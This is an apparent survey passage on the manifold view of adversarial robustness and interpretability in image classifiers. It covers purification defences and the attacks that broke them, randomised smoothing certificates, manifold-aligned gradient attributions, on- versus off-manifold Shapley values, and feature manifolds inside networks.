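If an image moves farther from the manifold than the reach, the nearest point on the manifold can belong to another class. For example, if two classes lie on parallel sheets 2 units apart, the reach is 1. Projection undoes a perpendicular step of 0.9 toward the other sheet, but after a step of 1.1 it moves the image to the wrong sheet. Where classes meet, the reach is zero, and much smaller steps can bring an image closer to the wrong class. Suppose the 1s and 7s lie on two lines that cross at an angle of 20°. A 7 that is 1 unit from the crossing has to move only 0.17 to be closer to the 1s. A small reach does no harm if it comes from a single class folding back on itself, because the nearest points on both folds have the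 same label.

Even a perfect projection only confines the attacker to the manifold, so the classifier must also withstand attacks there. When Shamir and colleagues restricted attacks to directions tangent to the manifold, the attacks used larger perturbations than unrestricted ones but still succeeded.

### MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders trained on clean images. Detectors reject an input if the autoencoder rebuilds it poorly, or if the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt versions differ too much. A "reformer" then rebuilds the remaining inputs and passes them to the classifier. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, accuracy on MNIST was above 99% for nine of ten attacks. An attacker who knew the reformer's parameters could defeat it every time. Meng and Chen therefore trained several autoencoders and picked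 one at random for each input, which raised accuracy against one strong attack from 0% to 80%.

PixelDefend uses a probability model, a PixelCNN, instead of an explicit manifold. The PixelCNN gives each pixel value a probability based on the values before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the image. Finding the most probable image near the input is too hard, so PixelDefend goes through the pixel values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within a set distance of the original. If this distance is too small, the image stays improbable, and if it is too large, the content may change.

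Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, came closest to literal projection. They trained a generator G that turns a short code z into an image. For each input x, gradient descent from several random starting codes searches for

z* = the code that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²,

and the classifier receives G(z*) instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that, under ideal training, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero. This supports the claim that projection preserves clean images. That it also removes adversarial changes was their hypothesis.

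### How attackers got past the early defences

Keeping MagNet's autoencoders secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders and built examples that fooled them all. These examples also fooled MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Attacking MagNet instead of an undefended network raised the average L2 distortion only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

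They also broke APE-GAN, which trains a network to turn attacked images back into clean ones. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the "restored" images were 5.8 away, so the attack had made the defence amplify the perturbation.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are difficult to attack with ordinary gradients, because the gradient has to pass through a long computation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Let g be the purifier and f the classifier's score. Since g(x) ≈ x, they ran the purifier as usual but treated its derivative as that of the identity:

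gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x).

This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Under this attack, PixelDefend's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%, at an L-infinity limit of 0.031. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

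"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes two attacks on Defense-GAN. The first searched the generator's codes for an image G(z) close to x but misclassified. The search found one for every MNIST image tried, with an average distortion only 1.46 times that needed against an undefended network. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, but Defense-GAN's gradient descent is imperfect and moved them elsewhere, which stopped the attack. A more accurate projection would therefore have made the defence weaker against this attack. The second attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy only to 55%.

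### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which does not look for a nearest point at all:

1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 and 1 and add noise to the attacked image xₐ, giving √α·xₐ + √(1 − α)·n. Here n is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 per coordinate, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step, a diffusion model estimates which direction leads to more probable images, and the method moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise.
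3. Classify the result.

The noise is meant to mask the perturbation. With the standard noise schedule, t* = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps, while the usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each value by at most 8 steps. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more similar as noise increases.

Too much noise also destroys the image's content. Nie and colleagues bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one, and this bound grows with t*. At t* = 0 the bound equals the size of the attack, so it never guarantees that purification brings an image closer to the original. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, its noise term alone is more than 13 in the L2 norm, while the attack measures at most 1.74.

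In their experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they raised t*, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best noise level was always small, but it depended on the type of attack.

### Robust accuracies from 2022 to 2026

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. This was more than five percentage points above the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture trained without extra data. On ImageNet, they reported 40.93% with a ResNet-50 against perturbations of up to 4/255.

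DiffPure is hard to test for two reasons. Computing an exact gradient requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can exceed a computer's memory, so Nie and colleagues reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation, which introduces numerical errors. The purifier also draws new random numbers on every run, so a perturbation that works once may fail the next time. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many runs.

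Later researchers improved both parts of the test. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found projected gradient descent more effective than AutoAttack against such defences. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss on the intermediate images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients by storing only the image after each step and recomputing the rest. It also found DiffPure weaker than first claimed. *ADBM* (2024) used exact gradients and averaged them over many runs. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) also used exact gradients, then purified each finished adversarial example 50 times and classified it by the average result.

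| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 2022 | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 2023 | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | 2023 | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* | 2024 | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | 2026 | 42.75% |

These figures are not strictly comparable. When Du and colleagues re-tested DiffAttack's method with 50 purifications per image, accuracy was 61.57%, so some of its successes had depended on favourable randomness in the purification. Their own figure comes from 510 images and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. On 100 ImageNet images, they reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 defended by purification to 22%.

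The remaining robustness is considerable for a classifier that was not trained on adversarial examples. It is close to the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for early adversarial training, though far below the record of 73.71%. Other purifiers fared worse. The robustness of one that uses an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to probable images, fell from 54.90% to 6.08%.

The earlier test of the energy-based purifier had used BPDA, the technique that broke PixelDefend. BPDA is almost useless against DiffPure; Du and colleagues found that it left accuracy at 86.08%. *TARO* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 88.56% for a new diffusion purifier, but the attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient, so the figure is little evidence of robustness until someone attacks the defence with exact gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) likewise warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness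 of diffusion models, although it uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training.

### Where purified images end up

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean images, although the original argument was that it should bring them closer. The average L2 distance from the clean images rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. With a denoising method that adds no fresh noise, the distance still rose to 2.81.

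Much of this movement is random. When Yuezhang and Wei fixed the purifier's random numbers, the radius of a cloud of slightly altered copies of one image shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier therefore moves the whole neighbourhood of an image elsewhere and compresses it. Purifiers that compressed the neighbourhood more were also more robust when their random numbers were fixed. Yuezhang and Wei's theoretical analysis suggests that purifiers mainly compress off-manifold directions and largely preserve on-manifold ones.

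This result suggests a weaker version of the third premise. A purifier only has to send the clean and attacked versions of an image to almost the same place, and that place must have the right label but need not be the image's original position. Projection onto a flat 30-dimensional manifold would shrink a cloud of random perturbations in 3,072 dimensions to about a tenth of its radius. The measured shrinkage, to about a quarter of the radius, is weaker but similar in kind.

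The rest of the reported robustness comes from randomness that makes good attacks hard to find. Nie and colleagues found earlier that accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86% when they removed the randomness from the denoising steps. Yuezhang and Wei cite a later figure of 16.8% for tests that control all of the purifier's randomness. A real attacker may not know the random numbers in advance, so the 16.8% figure measures how much the purification itself contributes rather than realistic robust accuracy.

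### Broken defences and the manifold account

A successful attack on a purifier shows that at least one premise is false, but it doesn't show which one. Kindermans and Staats argue that the off-manifold hypothesis is sound and that these defences failed because learning a good manifold with a generative model is extremely difficult. Their Squiggles experiments support this view, since attacks restricted to a known manifold had little effect.

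A test by Du and colleagues also suggests that the quality of the learned manifold matters and that denoising alone is not enough. When they purified CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food, robust accuracy was only 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for a model of the same type trained on CIFAR-10.

The attack on Defense-GAN's generator suggests the opposite, because it would defeat even a perfect projection onto the generator's images. But those images only approximate the true manifold of handwritten digits, so the result does not show which premise failed. The attack may have found unrealistic images that the generator should not produce, which would violate the second premise, or realistic digits that the classifier got wrong, which would violate the fourth.

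Squiggles could help to separate the two causes. Researchers could search its known codes for the curve nearest to an attacked image, use that curve as the purified input, and recompute its true label. The classifier would be at fault if attacks still succeeded without changing the true label, and the generative model would be at fault if they succeeded only against learned purifiers. The published attacks on PixelDefend and DiffPure report accuracy without this check, so they are strong evidence against the defences but weak evidence against the manifold account of vulnerability. A successful purifier would not confirm that account either, because it might work simply by removing small changes in every direction.

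### Denoising with a certificate

Randomised smoothing avoids these uncertainties by proving that no attack below a certain size can work. It classifies many copies of an input x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and assume p is above ½. The label then cannot change under any perturbation whose L2 norm is less than

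R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Of all the regions that contain a share p of the noisy copies, the one that loses the most when the noise is shifted by δ is a half-space, bounded by a flat surface at right angles to δ. Its share after the shift is

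Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. The argument holds for any classifier and any data. It does not require the data to lie on a manifold, the manifold to have a positive reach, or the attack to point in a particular direction.

Ordinary classifiers perform badly on very noisy images, so p is low and the certified radius is small or there is no certificate at all. Denoised smoothing therefore puts a denoiser in front of the classifier, which raises p by making the noisy copies look more like the classifier's training images. The certificate is valid even if the denoiser models the data poorly, though a better model gives a larger certified radius.

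*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) estimated approximate certified accuracy for a purifier in this way, with σ set to 0.12 and 0.25. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and others used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, 30 percentage points more than the original denoised smoothing.

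A radius of 0.5 is small for ImageNet. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 pixel values, it changes each by a third of a brightness step, while the L-infinity limit of 4/255 allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 6.1. Larger radii are hard to certify because one has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

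DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, so a majority vote over many runs would have a certificate. At t* = 0.1, its noise corresponds to a σ of about 0.17, which limits the certified L2 radius to 0.65 with 100,000 runs per image. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an L2 norm of 1.74, so this radius is too small to confirm the robust accuracies in the table.

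## Input gradients as explanations and their alignment with the data manifold

Many explanations of an image classifier's decision start from the input gradient, which attackers also use to construct adversarial examples. If the data manifold has few dimensions, most of this gradient describes changes that never occur in real images, so it is unclear what that part explains.

An attribution assigns each pixel value a number for how much it contributed to the output. Four common methods use the gradient of the predicted class's score:

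- A saliency map displays the gradient itself, pixel by pixel.
- Input times gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding pixel value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one, then multiplies each entry by the difference between the two.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.

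### What the data leave undetermined

Suppose that all real inputs lie on the line y = 0 in a plane, and that the score is

f(x, y) = x + cy.

If a model's score is x + cy and y is zero in every real input, the score on real inputs is x for any value of c. But the gradient is (1, c), with a part (1, 0) tangent to the data manifold and a part (0, c) normal to it. A saliency map based on this gradient therefore gives all the importance to x when c is 0, but gives y ten times as much as x when c is 10.

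If a smooth function h is zero everywhere on the data manifold, its gradient there is normal to the manifold. Adding h to a model f therefore leaves its predictions on real inputs unchanged, but can change the normal part of its gradient. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that this normal part can be chosen almost freely, even when the manifold is curved, because one can extend a smooth function from the manifold to the whole space and choose its slopes in the normal directions. If CIFAR-10 has 30 intrinsic dimensions, a model's behaviour on the manifold fixes only 30 of the gradient's 3,072 components. Someone can therefore change a model's explanations without changing its predictions on real data. Directions in a network's hidden layers are underdetermined in the same way.

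Input times gradient happens to avoid the problem on the line y = 0, because multiplying by y removes the second entry. It fails on a tilted line. Suppose two inputs are equal in all real data, and the score is

f(x₁, x₂) = (½ + c)x₁ + (½ − c)x₂.

The model outputs x for every real input (x, x). At (1, 1), input times gradient attributes ½ + c to the first feature and ½ − c to the second. These attributions sum to 1 for any c, but their split depends on c. The first feature gets all the credit when c = ½, the second gets it all when c = −½, and they get 10.5 and −9.5 when c = 10. Integrated Gradients with (0, 0) as the baseline gives the same attributions, even though its path stays on the data manifold. On a curved manifold, the straight path usually leaves the data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists alternatives, including paths defined by a generative model.

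SmoothGrad removes a normal slope only if the slope varies over distances comparable to the noise. For example, adding 10a·sin(y/a) to the score gives it a normal slope of 10 on the data, and noise with a standard deviation of 2a reduces the averaged slope to 1.35. A linear term cy has the same slope everywhere, so SmoothGrad leaves that slope unchanged.

The part of a trained network's input gradient that is perpendicular to the data manifold is not completely arbitrary. Melamed and colleagues showed that, for data in a linear subspace, it can come from the random starting weights, and that regularisation shrinks it. It is also a real property of the model, since it determines how easily an attack off the manifold succeeds. Whether it belongs in an explanation of a decision about a real image is debatable.

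### Do tangent attributions explain better?

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that a gradient-based attribution is more structured and explanatory the more it lies in the tangent space of the data manifold. They reason that a change along the tangent space produces another realistic image, which a person can interpret, while a change normal to it usually looks like noise. They measure alignment by dividing the length of an attribution's tangent part by its total length. For a gradient (1, c), whose first component is tangent and second is normal, this fraction is 1/√(1 + c²), which is 1 for c = 0 and about 0.1 for c = 10. For a random vector, the fraction is about √(k/D), where k is the dimension of the manifold and D that of the input space, so only higher values indicate a relation to the data.

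Like Shamir and colleagues, Bordt and colleagues took tangent spaces from the decoder of an autoencoder. For MNIST, they generated a new dataset by decoding random codes into digits and labeling them with an auxiliary classifier, so that every image lay exactly on a known 10-dimensional manifold. For more complex images, they replaced each original with its reconstruction. The classifiers they explained were therefore trained on the autoencoder's images, which makes the tangent spaces more accurate but leaves out any detail the autoencoder loses.

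They tested six datasets: the generated digits at two sizes, handwritten characters from EMNIST, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, and retina photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease. On the smaller digits, the fraction averaged 0.31 for the gradient and 0.40 for input times gradient, against 0.10 for a random vector. On the CIFAR-10 images that they later showed to people, the averages were 0.27 and 0.43, against about 0.22 for a random vector.

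Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and input times gradient were more aligned than the plain gradient in nearly every case, though SmoothGrad did not improve alignment on the smaller digits. Input times gradient had the highest fraction on the smaller digits and CIFAR-10, while SmoothGrad had the highest on EMNIST and both medical datasets. Enlarging the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which leaves k at 10, lowered the fractions for all the methods. The margin over chance on the X-rays may be smaller than it looks, because a code of 7,168 numbers for images of 57,344 pixels implies a random fraction of 0.35, not the 0.20 that Bordt and colleagues give.

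Part of the advantage of input times gradient could come from the multiplication itself. If a digit's background is black, multiplying by the pixel values sets the attribution there to zero. The background hardly varies between nearby digits, so most of the removed attribution is normal to the manifold. If the tangent vectors were confined to a fifth of the 1,024 pixels, random noise restricted to those pixels would have a tangent-space fraction of √(10/205) ≈ 0.22, more than twice the usual baseline, despite containing no information about the model.

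Bordt and colleagues also asked 30 students, most with no machine learning experience, to compare pairs of attributions. The students could answer that there was no difference.

| Comparison | Question | Average fractions | Chose less aligned | Chose more aligned | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and input times gradient, CIFAR-10 | Which highlights the object better? | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 | 217 | 47 |
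| Normal and tangent parts, MNIST | Which is more structured? | 0 and 1 | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Two attributions of one digit, MNIST | Which is more structured? | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 | 315 | 142 |

This is strong evidence that tangent attributions look more structured, but weaker evidence that they explain more. Even a random vector in the tangent space has structure, because it is a mixture of changes that the decoder can produce. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this and call alignment necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. The CIFAR-10 question is closer to what an explanation should do, but input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the photograph itself, which could make the object easier to recognise.

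The remove-and-retrain test evaluates attributions without relying on human judgement. It blanks out the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. On the smaller digits, input times gradient did best of the four methods. But ranking pixels by how strongly the tangent space involves them did better still, even though that ranking doesn't use the classifier. A high score may therefore show only that an attribution picks out the pixels where images vary. Bordt and colleagues note that this ranking would fail on images that also contain irrelevant objects, since those vary too.

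They also prove that good generalisation doesn't guarantee alignment. In their example, the data lie on a closed curve, half of which runs parallel to the first coordinate axis and half at right angles to it. The sign of the first coordinate determines the label. The gradient of a classifier with the widest possible margin and no errors points along the first axis everywhere, so the gradient is tangent to the curve on about half the data and normal to it on the other half.

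The example also raises a difficulty for the hypothesis. The gradient correctly identifies the only coordinate that matters, even where it is normal to the curve. At those points, its tangent part is zero because no small step along the data changes the score, but an explanation of what the decision depends on should still include the first coordinate. Tangent alignment is better suited to explaining the effect of small, realistic changes to an input than to identifying which input coordinates a model uses.

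### Why robust networks have readable gradients

The gradients of adversarially trained networks often show recognisable outlines of the object, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training with L2 attacks raised the gradient's average tangent fraction from 0.31 to 0.68 on the smaller digits, and also raised it on the other datasets they compared. In ordinary training, the fraction started at the level of a random vector, rose quickly, then declined as the network fitted its labels more closely, but adversarial training prevented this decline.

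In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) suggested that adversarial training brings gradients closer to the image manifold. They attacked networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, passed the attacked images through an encoder and decoder trained on clean images, and measured how far each attacked image was from its reconstruction. Images that fooled robust networks were closer to the learned manifold than images that fooled ordinary networks, and training against stronger attacks reduced the distance further. The two sets of images are not perfectly matched, because they left out failed attacks and robust networks are fooled on fewer images.

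They conjecture that adversarial training removes boundary tilting. For f(x, y) = x + cy, an L2 attack of size ε can lower the score by ε√(1 + c²). A larger c lets the attacker lower the score further without improving the classifier on the data, so adversarial training should push c towards zero. The dimpled manifold model leads to a similar expectation, since deeper dimples require a smaller normal gradient.

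If the low-variance direction is informative, there is a price. Take again the two classes with means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along the two axes. These are the results for the most accurate linear classifier and for the one that best withstands L2 attacks of size 0.2:

| Weights | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of gradient's length along the first axis |
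|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 92% | 50% | 0.10 |
| (1, 0.55) | 85% | 80% | 0.88 |

The robust classifier's gradient follows the main direction of the data, but the classifier discards most of the information in the second coordinate.

Kim and colleagues found a comparable trade-off on CIFAR-10. They used remove-and-retrain and its opposite, which blanks out the pixels ranked least important, so a good attribution should preserve accuracy. Networks trained against stronger attacks were less accurate on clean images, but their gradients generally scored better on both tests. The exception was the plain gradient of networks trained with L2 attacks, on the second test. These results suggest that the gradients of robust networks are informative as well as visually appealing, although the success of the tangent space alone on MNIST is a reason for caution about such tests.

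Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect readable gradients to robustness off the manifold. They add slight Gaussian noise u with variance σ² per coordinate. The score then changes by about ∇f·u, and the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise keeps only its normal part, the average squared change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's normal part. The ratio of the two is therefore

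‖normal part of ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

which is c²/(1 + c²) in the running example. A low ratio means both that the model is relatively robust off the manifold and that its gradient is nearly tangent. For the generated digits, the fractions measured by Bordt and colleagues correspond to ratios of 0.90 for the ordinary network and 0.54 for the robust one, so more than half of the robust network's response to slight noise still comes from the normal directions.

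This equivalence holds for any differentiable model, so it can't explain why robust training in particular produces tangent gradients. To explain that, Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which splits into a tangent part and a normal part. A network needs some tangent gradient to separate the classes, so reducing the tangent part conflicts with fitting the data. The normal part should shrink first because reducing it doesn't create this conflict. They describe this as an argument, not a proof, and support it with experiments.

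In those experiments, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and many strengths of regularisation. They estimated tangent spaces with an autoencoder. They also measured how similar each network's gradients looked to the output of a diffusion model, which points towards more probable images. Three regimes emerged:

- With weak regularisation, the networks were accurate but sensitive to off-manifold noise, and their gradients looked little like the diffusion model's output.
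- With moderate regularisation, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. The similarity peaked in this range.
- With excessive regularisation, the networks became insensitive to on-manifold changes too, and both accuracy and similarity declined.

The pattern was consistent across the training methods. Similarity also rose with robustness on ImageNet. On a 64 by 64 version of ImageNet, similarity and accuracy both fell when the researchers made the networks excessively robust, which fits the argument about the penalty. But similarity to a diffusion model's output measures whether a gradient resembles a natural image, not whether it shows what the network used.

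Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the data manifold is the wrong target. In photographs of cats and dogs, the background varies from image to image, so changes to the background can be tangent to the data manifold even if they have nothing to do with the label. They call the informative part of an image the signal and the rest the distractor, and prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, which knows the true class probabilities, lie on a "signal manifold". They tested this by adding a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and a robust network much less so. The distinction has limits because they define the signal as a set of pixels. If a dataset mixes pictures of animals with pictures of deep space, the background helps predict the class, and no part of the image is a pure distractor.

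### Tangent projection

Changing how a network is trained is not always possible. Anders and colleagues instead propose to change the explanation by projecting the gradient onto the tangent space. With U again standing for the matrix of perpendicular unit tangent vectors, the explanation becomes

UUᵀ∇f(x).

In the running example, projection turns the gradient (1, c) into (1, 0) for every c. More generally, models that agree on the manifold have the same projected gradient, however they differ off it. In their experiments, projected explanations were also less noisy and much harder to manipulate.

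The projected gradient is only as accurate as the estimate of the tangent space. In the running example, its correct length is 1 for every c. If the estimated tangent line is off by 5°, the length becomes |cos 5° + c·sin 5°|, which is 0.996 when c is 0, 1.87 when c is 10, and 9.7 when c is 100. An error in the tangent space therefore distorts the result most when the normal gradient is large, which is also when the projection is most needed. An estimate with too many dimensions lets part of the normal gradient back in, and one with too few removes part of the tangential gradient.

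For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat space to each image and its nearest neighbours. The images in CIFAR-10 were too far apart for this, so they used an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They say the task takes a lot of computation and is difficult for datasets like ImageNet. It is also hard to know how many tangent directions to keep, because estimates of intrinsic dimension vary so much.

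Even an exact projection of the gradient onto the data manifold can be misleading about which inputs a model uses. If inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model is f = x₁, the gradient is (1, 0), but the projected gradient is (½, ½). This gives half the credit to x₂, which does not appear in the model's formula. A popular method that doesn't use gradients has the same problem.

### Shapley values on and off the manifold

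Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. In machine learning, the players are the inputs, and v(S) stands for the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. An input's Shapley value is the average change in v when it becomes known, taken over all the orders in which one could reveal the inputs. With two inputs, the first one gets

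φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

A model needs all its inputs, so the unknown ones have to be filled in. The off-manifold method, also called marginal or interventional, fills them in with values from other data points, regardless of the known inputs. This can combine an age under 16 with a driving licence, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) points out. The on-manifold, or conditional, method averages the model's output only over values that could occur together with the known ones. The two methods agree if the inputs are independent.

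In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the on-manifold method. Because of the indeterminacy of f + h, two models that agree on all real data can have different off-manifold values, but their on-manifold values are always the same. They compared two networks that predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. The networks agreed on over 98.5% of the data, but one made no direct use of the person's sex. That network's off-manifold value for sex was zero, though its predictions still depended on sex indirectly through the other inputs. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

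Frye and colleagues also built a task where the correct explanation is known. Each data point consists of 20 noisy copies of a hidden 0 or 1, but in the outliers, which make up 1% of the data, the first five copies have the opposite value. A model detected every outlier, so a correct explanation should rank those five inputs highest. The off-manifold values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while the on-manifold values failed far less often. Splicing two normal data points together can itself create an outlier, so the off-manifold method starts from an inaccurate estimate of how the model behaves on ordinary data.

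The main objection is that on-manifold values give credit to inputs the model never uses. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation ρ. The model is f = x₁. If only x₂ is known, the best guess for x₁ is ρx₂, which leads to these results:

| | Off-manifold | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ known | x₁ | x₁ |
| Only x₂ known | 0 | ρx₂ |
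| Both known | x₁ | x₁ |
| Credit for x₁ | x₁ | x₁ − ρx₂/2 |
| Credit for x₂ | 0 | ρx₂/2 |

With ρ = 0.85 and the input (0.5, 1), the on-manifold method gives 0.075 to the input that the model uses and 0.425 to the one it ignores. The ignored input gets more credit whenever x₁ lies between 0 and ρx₂, which happens with probability arcsin(ρ)/π, or 32%. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics simulated this case in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) and found that the ignored input got more credit at more than 30% of 500 points.

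The objection is stronger here than when the two inputs are always equal. If they are equal, f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output on all real data, so someone who cares only about real data has no reason to credit one input over the other. But with a correlation of 0.85, the data spread over the whole plane and the two models give clearly different outputs on them, yet the on-manifold method still credits x₂.

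Rozenfeld concludes that the on-manifold method is fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation. When x₂ becomes known, the expected value of x₁ shifts as if x₂ had caused it, although changing the model's second input would not change the first. Rozenfeld considers the off-manifold method's unrealistic combinations of inputs a practical problem that better data or models could reduce.

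Frye and colleagues instead intend their on-manifold values to measure how much the model depends on the information in an input. In one test, they predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of inputs and measured the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug. The on-manifold values of a single model closely matched these gains. This information is useful to an auditor. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, where a model can discriminate through a proxy such as a person's neighbourhood, and notes that some researchers therefore want indirect influence to count. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends off-manifold values for explaining a model and on-manifold values for exploring relationships in the data. In the census example,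 an auditor looking for the effects of sex on predictions would need the on-manifold values, while a programmer checking which inputs the network uses would need the off-manifold values.

On-manifold values are also harder to compute, because they require learning how the inputs depend on each other. Frye and colleagues tried a generative model that fills in the missing inputs, and a separate network that predicts the model's output directly from the known ones. They scored each method by its mean squared error in predicting the model's output on the full input. On MNIST, the error was 0.0448 for off-manifold splicing, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for the direct network. Some error is unavoidable, since the known pixels don't determine the output. On the drug data, they could compute the lowest possible error, which was 0.0436, and the direct network came close with 0.0441.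 However, each model one wants to explain needs its own direct network.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which fills in missing inputs as the off-manifold method does but discards any combination outside a region where data are common. In the simulation with ρ = 0.85, it ranked the unused input first for only 4% of points. They then tested a second model that matched the first within the region but depended heavily on x₂ outside it. The off-manifold method now ranked x₂ first for more than half the points, while ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

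The size of the region controls the compromise. A large region gives nearly the off-manifold values, and a small one excludes more of the model's behaviour away from the data. If the data lie very close to a manifold, the region must be thin to exclude unrealistic inputs. When two inputs are almost always equal, fixing one in such a region nearly determines the other, so ManifoldShap divides the credit for f = x₁ about equally between them, as the on-manifold method does.

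## Curved features inside networks

Attributions relate a network's output to its inputs. Other interpretability researchers study how the positions of the activations in between encode concepts. Most of this work starts from the idea that concepts correspond to straight directions, and the evidence for curved features is best understood as a challenge to that idea.

### Directions and cones

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly a sum of a few such directions:

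h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m.

Here v_i is the direction for concept i, and a_i measures how strongly the concept is present. Most of the a_i are zero for any given input. With superposition, there are more directions than dimensions, so the directions are only nearly perpendicular. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims. They dispute the claim that every representation lies along a line, but keep the claim that a model's state is a sparse sum of representations.

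If the a_i cannot be negative, the hypothesis implies that the activations together fill a union of cones. When three particular concepts are active, the activation can be anywhere in a three-dimensional cone, a wedge with its tip at the origin. Every other combination of concepts has its own cone. With 100,000 concepts, of which 50 are active at a time, there are about 10¹⁸⁵ cones.

This union is a stratified space, because its dimension at a point equals the number of active concepts, which varies between inputs. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations this way and notes that the active concept directions form a nearly perpendicular basis of the tangent space. The linear hypothesis is therefore compatible with a low intrinsic dimension, but not with a single smooth manifold.

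### What makes a feature a manifold

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a network represents the values of one concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) still describe an activation as a sparse sum, but each term is a point on a feature manifold instead of a multiple of a fixed direction. A fixed direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray.

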